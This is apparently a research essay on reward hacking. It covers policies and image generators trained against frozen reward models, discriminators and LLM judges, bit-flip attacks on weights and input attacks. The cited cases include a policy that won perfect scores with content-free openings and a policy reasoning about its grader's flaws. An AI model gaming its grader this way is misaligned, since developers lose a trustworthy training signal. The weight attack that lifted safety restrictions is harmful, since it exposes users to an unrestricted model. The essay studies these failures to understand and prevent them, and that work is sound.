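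Language models show a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues flipped bits in a model's weights to make it answer a chosen question falsely, for example that William Henry Harrison was the first president of the United States, while still answering other questions correctly. Their search rejected flips that did too much harm on unrelated text. The attack needed up to 50 flips, compared with one to three for a collapse. They also cite an attack that removed a model's safety restrictions with fewer than 25 flips.

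### Why ordinary training avoids these changes

Extreme weight settings lie close to trained ones, and an attacker can reach them by following the gradient. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one step was enough. Ordinary training uses the same gradient but moves in the opposite direction, because the attacker's changes would raise the loss on the training examples. Both processes change the same variables, so the training objective is what protects against these extreme settings.

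That protection covers only what the loss measures. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes small weight changes that leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the network much easier to fool with altered inputs. It proves that, for sufficiently deep networks that meet certain conditions, some weight setting keeps accuracy exactly the same but lowers robustness below any chosen level. Training with a loss computed on unaltered images does little to prevent such a setting. This fits the earlier experiment on spheres, in which ordinary training introduced errors into a network that had none.

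The choice of weights to train also matters. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 highest-ranked candidates for critical weights in OLMo-1B, using an ordinary training objective. The training loss fell, but accuracy on new questions dropped from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. Gradient descent can therefore ruin a model even with an ordinary objective, if it can adjust only a few very sensitive weights and the training loss does not reflect the damage.

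A reward model protects a policy in the same limited way. Training avoids weight changes that make the policy's responses score badly, so it avoids gibberish only if the reward model gives gibberish a low score.

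## Is a policy trained against a frozen reward model attacking that model's inputs?

Training a policy against a frozen reward model has the same objective as attacking the reward model, which is to get a high score. But an attacker changes a response directly and can follow the reward model's gradient, while a trainer changes the policy's weights, usually using only the scores of responses sampled from the policy.

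### The same highest score

Let R(x, y) be the frozen reward model's score for response y to prompt x. Without the KL penalty, the two problems are:

attack on one prompt, maximize over y: R(x, y)

policy training, maximize over θ: average over prompts x, and over responses y from the policy, of R(x, y)

The reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, and the policy writes the response. With unlimited capacity and search, training the policy and attacking the response directly would therefore have the same solution, which is the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The same holds for a GAN's generator trained against a frozen discriminator. The trained policy would be an amortized generator of attacks, producing in one pass what an attacker has to search for on each prompt.

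### Passing the gradient through the output

The closest match to an input attack occurs when the output is continuous, like an image or a robot's motor settings. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the gradient for this case by writing the output as y = g(ε, θ), where ε is random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the weights. The derivative can then move inside the average, and the chain rule gives

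slope for weight θₖ = average over ε of Σⱼ (∂R/∂yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂θₖ)

The factor ∂R/∂yⱼ is the input gradient that an attacker would follow, and ∂yⱼ/∂θₖ is how much the output yⱼ changes with the weight θₖ. If the policy is just y = μ + σε, with μ adjustable, then ∂y/∂μ is 1 and the training gradient is the attacker's gradient averaged over the noise.

Most policies can't follow the attacker's gradient so exactly. For example, suppose the reward model is the earlier network with weights (1, −2, 3), so that R = y₁ − 2y₂ + 3y₃, and the policy uses a single weight θ for all three outputs. An attack step of 0.1 adds (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) to the output and raises the score by 1.4. The slope of R with respect to θ is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so a training step of 0.1 adds 0.2 to every output and raises the score by only 0.4. If the policy had a separate weight for each output, it would take exactly the attacker's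 step.

### Learning from sampled scores

Text has no such gradient, because a choice between words cannot change by a small amount. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) explains that methods such as Gumbel-softmax get around this by relaxing the discrete choice into what is in effect a blend of the options. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) develops another relaxation.

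Ordinary policy gradients use sampled scores instead. If p(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, its average score is Σ p(y)R(y). Only p depends on the weights, so the gradient is Σ R(y)∇p(y). Since ∇p(y) equals p(y)∇log p(y), this becomes

∇(average score) = average over sampled y of R(y) · ∇log p(y)

The trainer samples responses, scores them, and moves the weights to make each response more likely in proportion to its score. In practice, the trainer first subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, so that responses scoring below it become less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient. It doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities add up to 1 and ∇log p(y) therefore averages zero.

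Training on sampled scores uses only the number the reward model outputs, so any program that produces scores could replace the model. When the gradient can also be computed by applying the chain rule through the reward model, both methods give the same gradient on average, but sampling scores usually makes the estimate much noisier.

The noise is worst for the finely coordinated patterns that input attacks exploit. Suppose the reward model is the earlier linear unit, with d = 150,528 inputs and weights of ±1/√d. The policy draws each pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an adjustable mean that starts at zero. Backpropagation through the reward model gives the exact slope of the expected reward with respect to every mean in one pass. If the slopes are instead estimated from the scores of N sampled images, the typical error in each is about 1/√N, while the slope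 itself has a size of only 1/√d. It takes about 150,000 scored images just to make the error as small as the slope.

The chain rule can give a noisier gradient estimate than sampling when the reward model has steep, erratic slopes, because the chain rule's noise depends on how steeply the score changes with the output.

### An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt: an ordinary one, a good one, and an exploit that people would reject but the reward model scores highest. Each response has a logit, an adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope for each logit:

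probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward at the start is 0.9 × 1 + 0.0999 × 2 + 0.0001 × 10 = 1.1008. The table shows the expected update at a learning rate of 1.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Expected change in logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | −0.0907 | 0.8825 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 2 | +0.0898 | 0.1173 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 10 | +0.0009 | 0.000107 |

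An attacker who compares the three scores picks the exploit immediately, however unlikely the policy was to write it. But the policy gradient multiplies the exploit's advantage of 8.9 by its probability of 0.0001, so the good response's logit rises about 100 times as fast as the exploit's.

This multiplication comes from how logits determine probabilities, not from the objective. If a trainer could adjust the three probabilities directly, their slopes would equal the rewards, 1, 2 and 10. One step of 0.1, corrected to keep the probabilities valid, would raise the exploit's probability to about 0.5. Nobody can train a language model this way, because that would require a separate adjustable probability for every possible response.

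If training continues with the exact logit gradient, the policy gives the good response about 99% of the time after 100 steps. The exploit's probability rises slightly at first, then falls to about 0.000006 near step 6,000 because the good response has taken nearly all the probability. It passes 50% only after about 23,000 steps. The reward model's flaw is the same throughout, so whether it does harm depends on how long training runs.

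Mei and colleagues proved that training with the exact gradient eventually reaches the highest-reward output when there are finitely many outputs and each has its own logit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in average reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best output has during training. In one of their examples, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 got close to the best output within 100 steps. With the 0.05 and 0.01 swapped, the policy stayed near the second-best output for more than 7,000 steps.

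They also studied an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied. The bonus keeps every output's probability above a fixed minimum and speeds up convergence, although the final policy still gives some probability to lower-scoring outputs. If the highest-scoring output is an exploit, the bonus helps training find it.

Sampling makes this slow process depend partly on chance. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that training on sampled rewards also reaches the best output in this simple setting, but with the same plateaus and sensitivity to the starting probabilities. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to arbitrary learning rates.

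In the three-response example, the exploit starts with a probability of 0.01%, so 1,000 sampled responses have only about a 10% chance of including it. If it does appear, an update based on that single sample, at a learning rate of 1, would raise its probability to about 95%. Averaged with 999 other samples, it would add less than 0.01 to the exploit's logit. Language model training commonly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips the objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. Clipping limits how much a large change in a response's probability can improve the objective on one batch.

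### One set of weights for every prompt

A real policy has no separate logit for each response. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on response y to prompt x also changes the probability of other responses to other prompts:

change in log p(y′|x′) ≈ η · (R(x, y) − baseline) · [∇log p(y′|x′) · ∇log p(y|x)]

The bracket is the same kind of inner product that determines side effects in ordinary training. Because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, training favors exploits that work on many prompts over those that work on only one, as with universal perturbations.

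Shared weights can also raise the probability of an exploit before the policy has ever written it. Suppose a response has five words, and one shared weight gives each a 1% chance of being a strange word that raises the reward model's score. The policy writes five strange words only once in 10 billion responses. If each strange word adds 1 point, about 5% of responses contain at least one, and rewarding these makes strange words more likely in all five positions. If the reward model instead gives 5 points only when all five words are strange, the gradient on the shared weight is 20 million times smaller. The best response and its score are the same in both cases, but only the gradual reward lets training approach that response in small steps.

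*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. This exploit was easy to reach because apologies are common in ordinary text and fit almost any prompt, so the policy could sample them early and reuse them everywhere. A meaningless string that raises the score on one prompt is unlikely to be sampled early or to work on other prompts.

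### FAR AI's case that training exploits the grader

The AI safety nonprofit FAR AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a system trained on another model's scores will tend to exploit them. The risk depends on whether the system can exploit the scoring model and whether training gives it an incentive to. FAR AI rates this incentive low for imitating people's responses but high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because a successful exploit raises the score that training maximizes.

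Imitation and policy training both follow ∇log p(y). In imitation, people write the responses and each one counts equally, so the objective doesn't reward a response just for exploiting a grader's errors. In policy training, the policy writes the responses, and the grader's score determines how strongly each one is reinforced.

FAR AI also argues that the main system needn't be sophisticated, since the algorithms that find adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool. As evidence, it cites its attack on the Go program KataGo, in which an opponent trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Training weights can therefore find severe failures in another network. But the opponent started from random play and could make any legal move, whereas a chatbot's policy starts out producing ordinary text, so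 it rarely produces bizarre responses.

Sampled scores have nevertheless been enough to find exploits in language models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), an attack policy raised its success rate from 1.1% to 100% using only scores from a fixed reward model. The initial 1.1% matters because it gave training some successful attacks to reinforce. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports policies whose scores became nearly perfect while their true accuracy stagnated.

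FAR AI is right about the incentive, but the incentive does not guarantee an exploit in every training run. In the simple model, training raises, in expectation, the logit of any response that scores above average, even if the score is a mistake. How soon that response becomes common depends on how often the policy produces it and what else training rewards.

### Turner's distinction between training and motivation

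Turner distinguishes between a system being trained by a grader's scores and being motivated to maximize them. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares a loss function to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it shapes. Similarly, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the final goal.

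Turner's main example is an AI meant to make diamonds. If training makes it care about diamonds, it will look for plans that produce them, but if training makes it care about a grader's ratings of its plans, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. He concludes that developers should try to produce the first kind of motivation, and that a training signal doesn't have to be one that a powerful system could safely maximize.

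The policy gradient is consistent with his distinction. The reward multiplies the gradient for responses the policy has written, and the formula doesn't require the policy to represent the reward or pursue it. The three-response example also supports his claim that a useful training signal can have dangerous maxima. After 100 steps, the policy almost always gives the good response, even though the exploit's score is five times as high.

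But a policy can learn to exploit a reward model without being motivated by reward. The three logits have no goals and no knowledge of the reward model, yet the exploit comes to dominate after enough steps. FAR AI similarly writes that the optimization process will "try" to exploit a helper even if the system it produces does not. Turner's distinction is therefore a better guide to what a trained system will search for on its own than to what further training will reinforce.

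Turner supports his view with human behavior. He argues that people learn their values through reward signals in the brain but do not simply maximize those signals. One of his examples is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends.

Another of Turner's examples is less reassuring. A 1986 medical article described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain, with a button to control it. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable, spent whole days pressing the button and neglected her family. Turner cites the case to show that human reward circuitry is unsafe to maximize. It also resembles an exploit that becomes powerful once found, since she could not have experienced this reward before the operation. But one patient is weak evidence about neural networks.

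### A policy that reasons about its grader

A capable language model may not have to find an exploit by chance. Its training data may describe the weaknesses of reward models, and it can infer what a particular grader is likely to reward. This reasoning does part of the attacker's search. In the three-response example, suppose it raises the exploit's starting probability to 10%, with the ordinary response at 81% and the good one at 9%. With the reward model unchanged, the expected change in the exploit's logit is now 0.80, against 0.0009 for the good response. Two exact gradient steps raise the exploit's probability to 92%, whereas before it took 23,000 steps to reach 50%.

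Motivation matters more for such a policy. If it understands the flaw but cares about the task, it may choose not to write the exploit, and training cannot directly reinforce a response the policy never produces. Turner's essay quotes a similar argument that children can avoid experiences that would change what they care about.

This protection works only if the policy almost never uses the exploit. If 1 in 10,000 responses used it, a training run with a million responses would include about 100 examples. When the policy writes out its reasoning before answering and the update includes that reasoning, a successful exploit reinforces the reasoning that led to it as well as the answer. Training could therefore strengthen a motive to please the grader, even if the policy rarely acted on that motive at first.

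Turner argues that reward signals may eventually stop mattering, because a superintelligent AI could secretly set its own learning rate to zero. He recommends focusing on the values that form earlier in training, when people can more easily supervise and inspect the system. Errors in the reward model therefore matter more during that period, because they can affect which values form.

FAR AI considers it a major advantage if people keep correcting the reward model during training, but warns that a policy may exploit the reward model faster than they can correct it. People can also make the same mistake as the reward model. In one case FAR AI mentions, a system learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so, and it fooled the human judges.

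## What happens when a generator is trained with gradients from the network it must satisfy?

A chatbot usually learns from scores given to its sampled outputs. An image generator can instead learn from the gradient of the frozen network that scores its images, which the chain rule carries back to the generator's weights. If this training still finds milder exploits than an input attack does, the reason must be that it changes weights instead of changing the input directly.

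### Networks that produce attacks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks to turn any image into an input attack. Their amortized generator g takes an image x and outputs an altered image x′ = g(x; θ), while the classifier f under attack stays frozen. The training problem is

minimize over θ: average over images of [ β · distance(x′, x) + distance(f(x′), s) ]

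Here, s is the list of class scores that the attacker wants. To make it, Baluja and Fischer copied the classifier's scores for the original image, set the target class to 1.5 times the highest score, and rescaled the list. A larger β keeps the altered image closer to the original. On handwritten digits, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one generator's success rate from 69% to 96%, but the altered digits resembled the originals less.

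*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) uses a hard limit instead of a penalty, rescaling the generator's output to fit the perturbation budget before adding it to the photograph. One type of generator takes a photograph as input and produces a perturbation for it. Another always receives the same random pattern, so it produces a single universal perturbation for every photograph. The table shows how many labels changed on 50,000 ImageNet photographs when each color value could change by up to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The first column of results comes from the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

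| Network | Universal, image-by-image algorithm | Universal, generator | Separate perturbations, generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.8% | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception | 78.9% (older version) | 82.7% | 98.3% |

On VGG-16, the generator that saw each photograph did worse than the one that made a single shared perturbation, even though the best separate perturbations must be at least as effective as the best shared one. When allowed changes of up to 7, the generator that saw each photograph left VGG-16 with 30% accuracy, while the per-image search in *DeepFool* fooled two other networks of that period with typical changes of 0.2 to 0.3.

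A generator can also beat a per-image search. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. AdvGAN adds a discriminator to the training loss so that the altered images look real. They tested AdvGAN on an adversarially trained digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
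|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 95.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 93.7% |
| Slower per-image optimization | 91.7% |
| AdvGAN's generator | 88.9% |

A perfect per-image search would do at least as well as the generator, because it could choose the same image the generator produces. The searches in this comparison must have stopped short of the best attack. The generator may have had an advantage because it learned from many images which changes work, while a per-image search starts from nothing each time.

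*AT-GAN* (2019) also found that its generator was the strongest attack on average against defended networks, although projected gradient descent was stronger on one ordinary network. The comparison is less even because the generator generates whole images without a perturbation budget.

### Cost and the amortization gap

A trained generator produces attacks much faster than per-image optimization. Xiao and colleagues produced 1,000 attacks in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for single gradient steps and more than three hours for per-image optimization. These times exclude training. Baluja and Fischer needed hours to train a generator against a large ImageNet classifier, so training one might take about as long as optimizing roughly a thousand images individually.

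The price of this speed is the amortization gap, the loss in quality that comes from using one network to answer for every input. The term comes from research on variational autoencoders, which describe each data point by a probability distribution over hidden variables. An encoder network can estimate that distribution in one pass, or an optimizer can fit it to each data point separately. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) defines the gap as the difference between the encoder's result and the best result for that data point. The equivalent for an attack is

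average over x of [ highest loss that any allowed change to x can cause − loss that the generator's change causes ]

Suppose the loss on one photograph has slopes (1, 0) with respect to two pixels, the loss on another has slopes (0, 1), and each change is limited to a Euclidean length of 1. Choosing the best change for each photograph separately raises each loss by 1. A generator that cannot distinguish the photographs must make the same change to both. Its best choice is to add (0.71, 0.71), which raises each loss by 0.71, or 0.29 less than the separate changes do.

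One cause of the gap is that the network has too little capacity. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that a larger encoder reduced the gap, and that the gap made up more of the total error on CIFAR-10 photographs than on handwritten digits. Training may also fail to find the network's best weights, which *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) counts separately as an optimization gap. A third cause is overfitting. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) traces most of the overfitting in one autoencoder to its encoder, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalizes worse. One remedy is to start from the network's output and optimize it for the individual input.

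Using the same weights for every image can also make a generator's attacks similar. Baluja and Fischer found that generators trained to output only a perturbation added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, such as a faint soccer ball in the lower left corner. Their attacks succeeded on 0% to 86% of images, depending on the generator and the target class. Generators that redrew the whole photograph succeeded on 57% to 92% and altered each image differently. One put a few orange dots on a dog's face, and the classifier labeled the image a volcano. How similar the attacks are therefore depends on the generator's design as well as its shared weights.

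### Image generators trained on a reward model's gradient

In these experiments the generator's whole purpose is to cause errors. Developers also use a frozen network's gradient to improve a generator that already makes good pictures. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that they ran for 50 denoising steps per picture. With z for the starting noise and c for the prompt, the objective is

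maximize over θ: average over c and z of r(image(z, c; θ), c)

The original weights stayed frozen, and training changed only small matrices added to them (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The first reward model rated how attractive an image is from 1 to 10, and the prompts named 45 common animals. These runs lasted 2,000 steps with four images per step. The pictures improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. The score rose more than 200 times as fast as with reinforcement learning on sampled scores, so using the gradient can also cause over-optimization much sooner.

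In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues saw a faster collapse when they passed the gradient back through every denoising step. Within two training epochs, the model generated the same image whatever the prompt. They avoided this by passing the gradient through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, at each update.

Part of that collapse may have come from unstable training rather than an efficient search for reward. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew explosively as it passed through more steps. With a reward model trained on human preferences, training with the gradient through all 50 steps raised the generator's score from 0.270 to 0.303, while using only the last step raised it to 0.347.

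Over-optimized images have other recognizable faults. Training on the human preference scores made pictures more colorful and less like photographs, and added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, too much training covered the images in fine texture and produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

Nearly identical images don't prove that the reward model is wrong. Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to deficiencies in the reward, but *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that maximizing the average reward without restrictions leads to it anyway. Even a perfect reward model might score one image highest for each prompt, and the objective doesn't reward variety. The extra arms and unwanted detail are clearer evidence of an exploit, since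 a person would count them as mistakes.

In an experiment similar to the attack on the pig, Clark and colleagues also trained the generator so that an ordinary ImageNet classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. People can see this change and understand why it might fool a classifier, whereas they can't see the change that made a classifier label the pig an airliner. But the objective didn't require the generator's change to be small, so the difference isn't due only to training weights instead of changing an input directly.

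### What delays the collapse?

Clark and colleagues compared three restraints by training the generator on one preference model and testing its images on another. The most effective was multiplying the added LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. Stopping early and penalizing KL divergence helped less. Randomly switching off 95% of the units in the attractiveness model did not prevent the collapse. Rewarding differences between images restored some variety, but it lowered the attractiveness score and could make the images overly stylized.

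Newer work compares training runs at the same reward to distinguish real improvements from slower training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty mainly slowed training. Once runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. When the only reward was a test of whether the requested objects appeared, the generator produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. The paper's remedy is to train on several rewards at once, so that a shortcut that raises one is more likely to lower another.

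*Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained several methods until their attractiveness scores approached 6, then compared them on other measures of quality. Its own method, which adjusts training according to the stage of denoising, was among the top two on every measure. The method performed well at scores below 7, but quality declined slightly late in training, which the paper calls inevitable.

### Searching for one image's starting noise

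A search can also leave the generator's weights alone and adjust the noise from which it starts:

maximize over z: r(image(z, c)) − penalty(z)

This is an input attack on the generator and reward model together. It resembles the earlier searches through a frozen generator, but it maximizes a reward instead of a unit's activation. The penalty keeps z similar to the random noise that the generator was trained on.

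Short searches can improve images. *ReNO* (2024) runs 10 to 50 gradient steps per image, which takes 20 to 50 seconds. It raised some prompt-following scores by over 20%, and users preferred its images. Clark and colleagues tried a 20-step noise search that made generating an image about 60 times slower.

Longer searches produce exploits even though the generator stays frozen. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) found that every sample from a small test model lay outside the data distribution after 1,000 gradient steps. *MIRA* (2025) reports that maximizing the reward alone often gives unnatural images with high contrast and oversaturated colors. These faults resemble some of those from weight training, so faults of this kind don't require changing the generator's weights.

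Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, combine the two approaches. They keep the image generator frozen and train a second network h that shifts the starting noise:

maximize over h's weights: average over z of [ r(image(z + h(z))) − ½‖h(z)‖² ]

This training replaces a separate noise search for each output. Eyring and colleagues report that it recovers a substantial portion, but not all, of the gain from searching each time.

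They also argue that keeping the noise distribution close to its original form keeps the distribution of images close too. This is compatible with *MIRA*, which shows that a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image, because *MIRA*'s result concerns a single point rather than a distribution. If z and z + h(z) have nearly the same distribution, the frozen generator must produce nearly the same mix of images, even if an individual z now leads to a different picture. That guarantee does not apply to a search that moves one z a short distance. The squared penalty in the formula only approximates the KL divergence, and the approximation is accurate when h changes slowly with z.

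### Freezing the discriminator

In the dispute over computer-generated faces, a commenter predicted that a generator would start to produce strange images if developers kept training it against a frozen discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) had already run this experiment in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* to test whether trained GANs reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network can improve its own objective while the other stays fixed.

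In one study, researchers ran six experiments, training three standard types of GAN on both handwritten digits and celebrity photographs. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell rapidly as soon as the discriminator was frozen, and the pictures "completely lost their quality".

They then repeated the experiments with a discriminator that could respond. At each generator step, the discriminator started from its trained weights and took 50 steps to improve, with a penalty for moving too far from those weights. This time, the loss and picture quality changed little. Both versions started with the same generators, so the damage came from the discriminator's inability to respond, not from the extra training alone.

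Suppose real data always equal 2, the generator outputs 1, and the discriminator's slope must stay between -1 and 1. The discriminator that best separates the two is D(x) = x, and its slope correctly pushes the output up. If the discriminator is then frozen, training pushes the output past 2 without limit, because a larger number always scores higher. A discriminator that kept learning would reverse its slope once the output passed 2. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) describes a related case in which a generator can fit a fixed discriminator perfectly without matching the data.

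These experiments support the commenter's prediction, with some limits. Farnia and Ozdaglar judged the pictures by eye, used small networks by current standards, and did not search for the pixels that the frozen discriminator would score highest. A GAN's discriminator is also unusually fragile. It has learned to separate real pictures from the generator's recent ones, so its scores may mean little for anything else. A reward model trained on many kinds of output could withstand more optimization.

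Xiao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they attacked classifiers whose weights they could not see. They trained a copy to imitate the target's outputs, then trained a generator to fool the copy. With the copy frozen, the attacks fooled two CIFAR-10 classifiers only 10% and 13% of the time. When they kept updating the copy with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images, success rose to 79% and 82%. The frozen copy probably predicted the target poorly on images unlike its training images, as a frozen reward model can predict people's judgments poorly.

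### Milder, slower or more uniform?

The number of optimization steps in these experiments gives a rough idea of how quickly exploits arrive.

| Experiment | What changes | Length of optimization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReNO* | One image's starting noise | 10 to 50 steps | Better images |
| *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* | Starting noise | 1,000 steps | All samples outside the data distribution |
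| Clark and colleagues | Weights added to the generator | Runs of 2,000 steps | Better images, then nearly identical ones |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Weights added to the generator | Two epochs | The same image for every prompt |
| Farnia and Ozdaglar | The generator's weights | 10,000 steps | Loss of all quality |

Training a generator's weights appears slower than attacking an ordinary classifier's input, which can take about 10 steps. The table doesn't show that training is slower than searching for starting noise, because the experiments used different generators, rewards and step sizes. Any delay applies only to the training run, after which the generator produces each new exploit in a single pass.

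The evidence that training weights makes exploits milder is weak. Fine-tuned generators made better pictures before they collapsed, so stopping early can help, but the results with frozen discriminators show that further training can remove this protection. The results at equal reward also suggest that the faults depend more on how high the score gets than on how fast it rises. The fairest test would compare images from weight training and noise search at equal scores. Clark and colleagues ran both methods against the same reward model but compared only the scores.

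There is better evidence that generators produce more uniform exploits. Among generators with very different objectives, some ended up adding nearly the same pattern to every photograph, and others drew the same image for every prompt. This uniformity can make an exploit easier to notice, since a person comparing a few pictures will see that they are alike. It helps less when the shared pattern is as faint as a universal perturbation.

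## Which exploits do trained policies find, and how do they differ from those of gradient search?

Trained language models usually exploit a scoring network with text they were already fairly likely to write, such as polished but wrong reasoning or an opening sentence with no answer after it. Gradient search on the scoring network's input more often produces text that nobody would write. Much of this difference comes from where the search starts. A policy that starts out writing nonsense learns to write high-scoring nonsense, and a game-playing policy that starts with random moves can learn winning play that looks absurd.

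### Both searches against the same reward models

*Reward Under Attack* uses both kinds of search against the same frozen networks, which makes it close to the fair comparison described earlier. The networks are process reward models, which score each step of a solution from 0 to 1 instead of judging only the final answer. Two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the solution's score is that of its last step. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model scores steps to locate the first mistake, so the solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step.

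The researchers first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores from the two larger models changed. Harmless changes in style (rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering the text) changed the average score by at most 0.04. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered the average by 0.45 for Skywork and 0.85 for Qwen. Inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.15 for Skywork and 0.78 for Qwen, but many of these solutions kept a high score even under Qwen.

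The gradient search started with wrong solutions to eight problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students. It looked for one sequence of 100 tokens that would raise the average score on all eight. The researchers then added the same sequence to wrong solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

| Reward model | 2024 problems, before | 2024 problems, after | 2025 problems, before | 2025 problems, after |
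|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion weights | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The search worked very well against the small Skywork model, hardly at all against the larger one, and not at all against Qwen. The successful sequences were mostly connecting words and formatting marks.

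The researchers then trained a policy with 1.5 billion weights on the 2024 problems, using only the reward model's scores. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces responses that score above the average of several responses to the same prompt. Against the small Skywork model, the policy's average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its true accuracy never passed 4%. Against Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, which announced a step-by-step solution, and wrote no mathematics.

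Training thus found a perfect exploit of the model that had withstood the gradient search. The two searches could change different things. Suppose a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, so Qwen scores it 0.2. The gradient search could add tokens before the solution to try to change how the model processed it, but the wrong step stayed in place, whereas the policy could leave out every step that might be wrong. The gradient search may also have been weak, since it ended with a lower score than it started with.

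Both searches succeeded against the small Skywork model. The gradient search added unnatural text to an otherwise unchanged incorrect solution, whereas the policy wrote elaborate solutions in fluent mathematical language. Training raised the policy's average score on the 2025 problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The editing test had shown no sign of this weakness, although it used the larger Skywork model. A model that is insensitive to style on ordinary solutions may not remain so once training searches for a style that raises the score.

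The remaining 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it did not come from solving many more problems. The policy was too small to solve more than a few at any stage. A more capable policy might find correct solutions first, and training would then reinforce those as well as the exploits.

### Replies that contain no answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar, accidental collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-weight policy on about 30,000 questions with known answers. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response matched the answer. This ought to be easier than judging quality without a correct answer to compare against.

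During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, despite a small penalty on that divergence. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It responded to 94% of them with the same short heading, the kind that normally introduces reasoning, and to nearly all the rest with similar openings. None of these replies contained an answer, but the judge accepted about 90% of them.

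To see how widespread the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. They gave the judges ten replies with no content, including punctuation marks, a blank space and generic openings in several languages, so every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
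|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the failed run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
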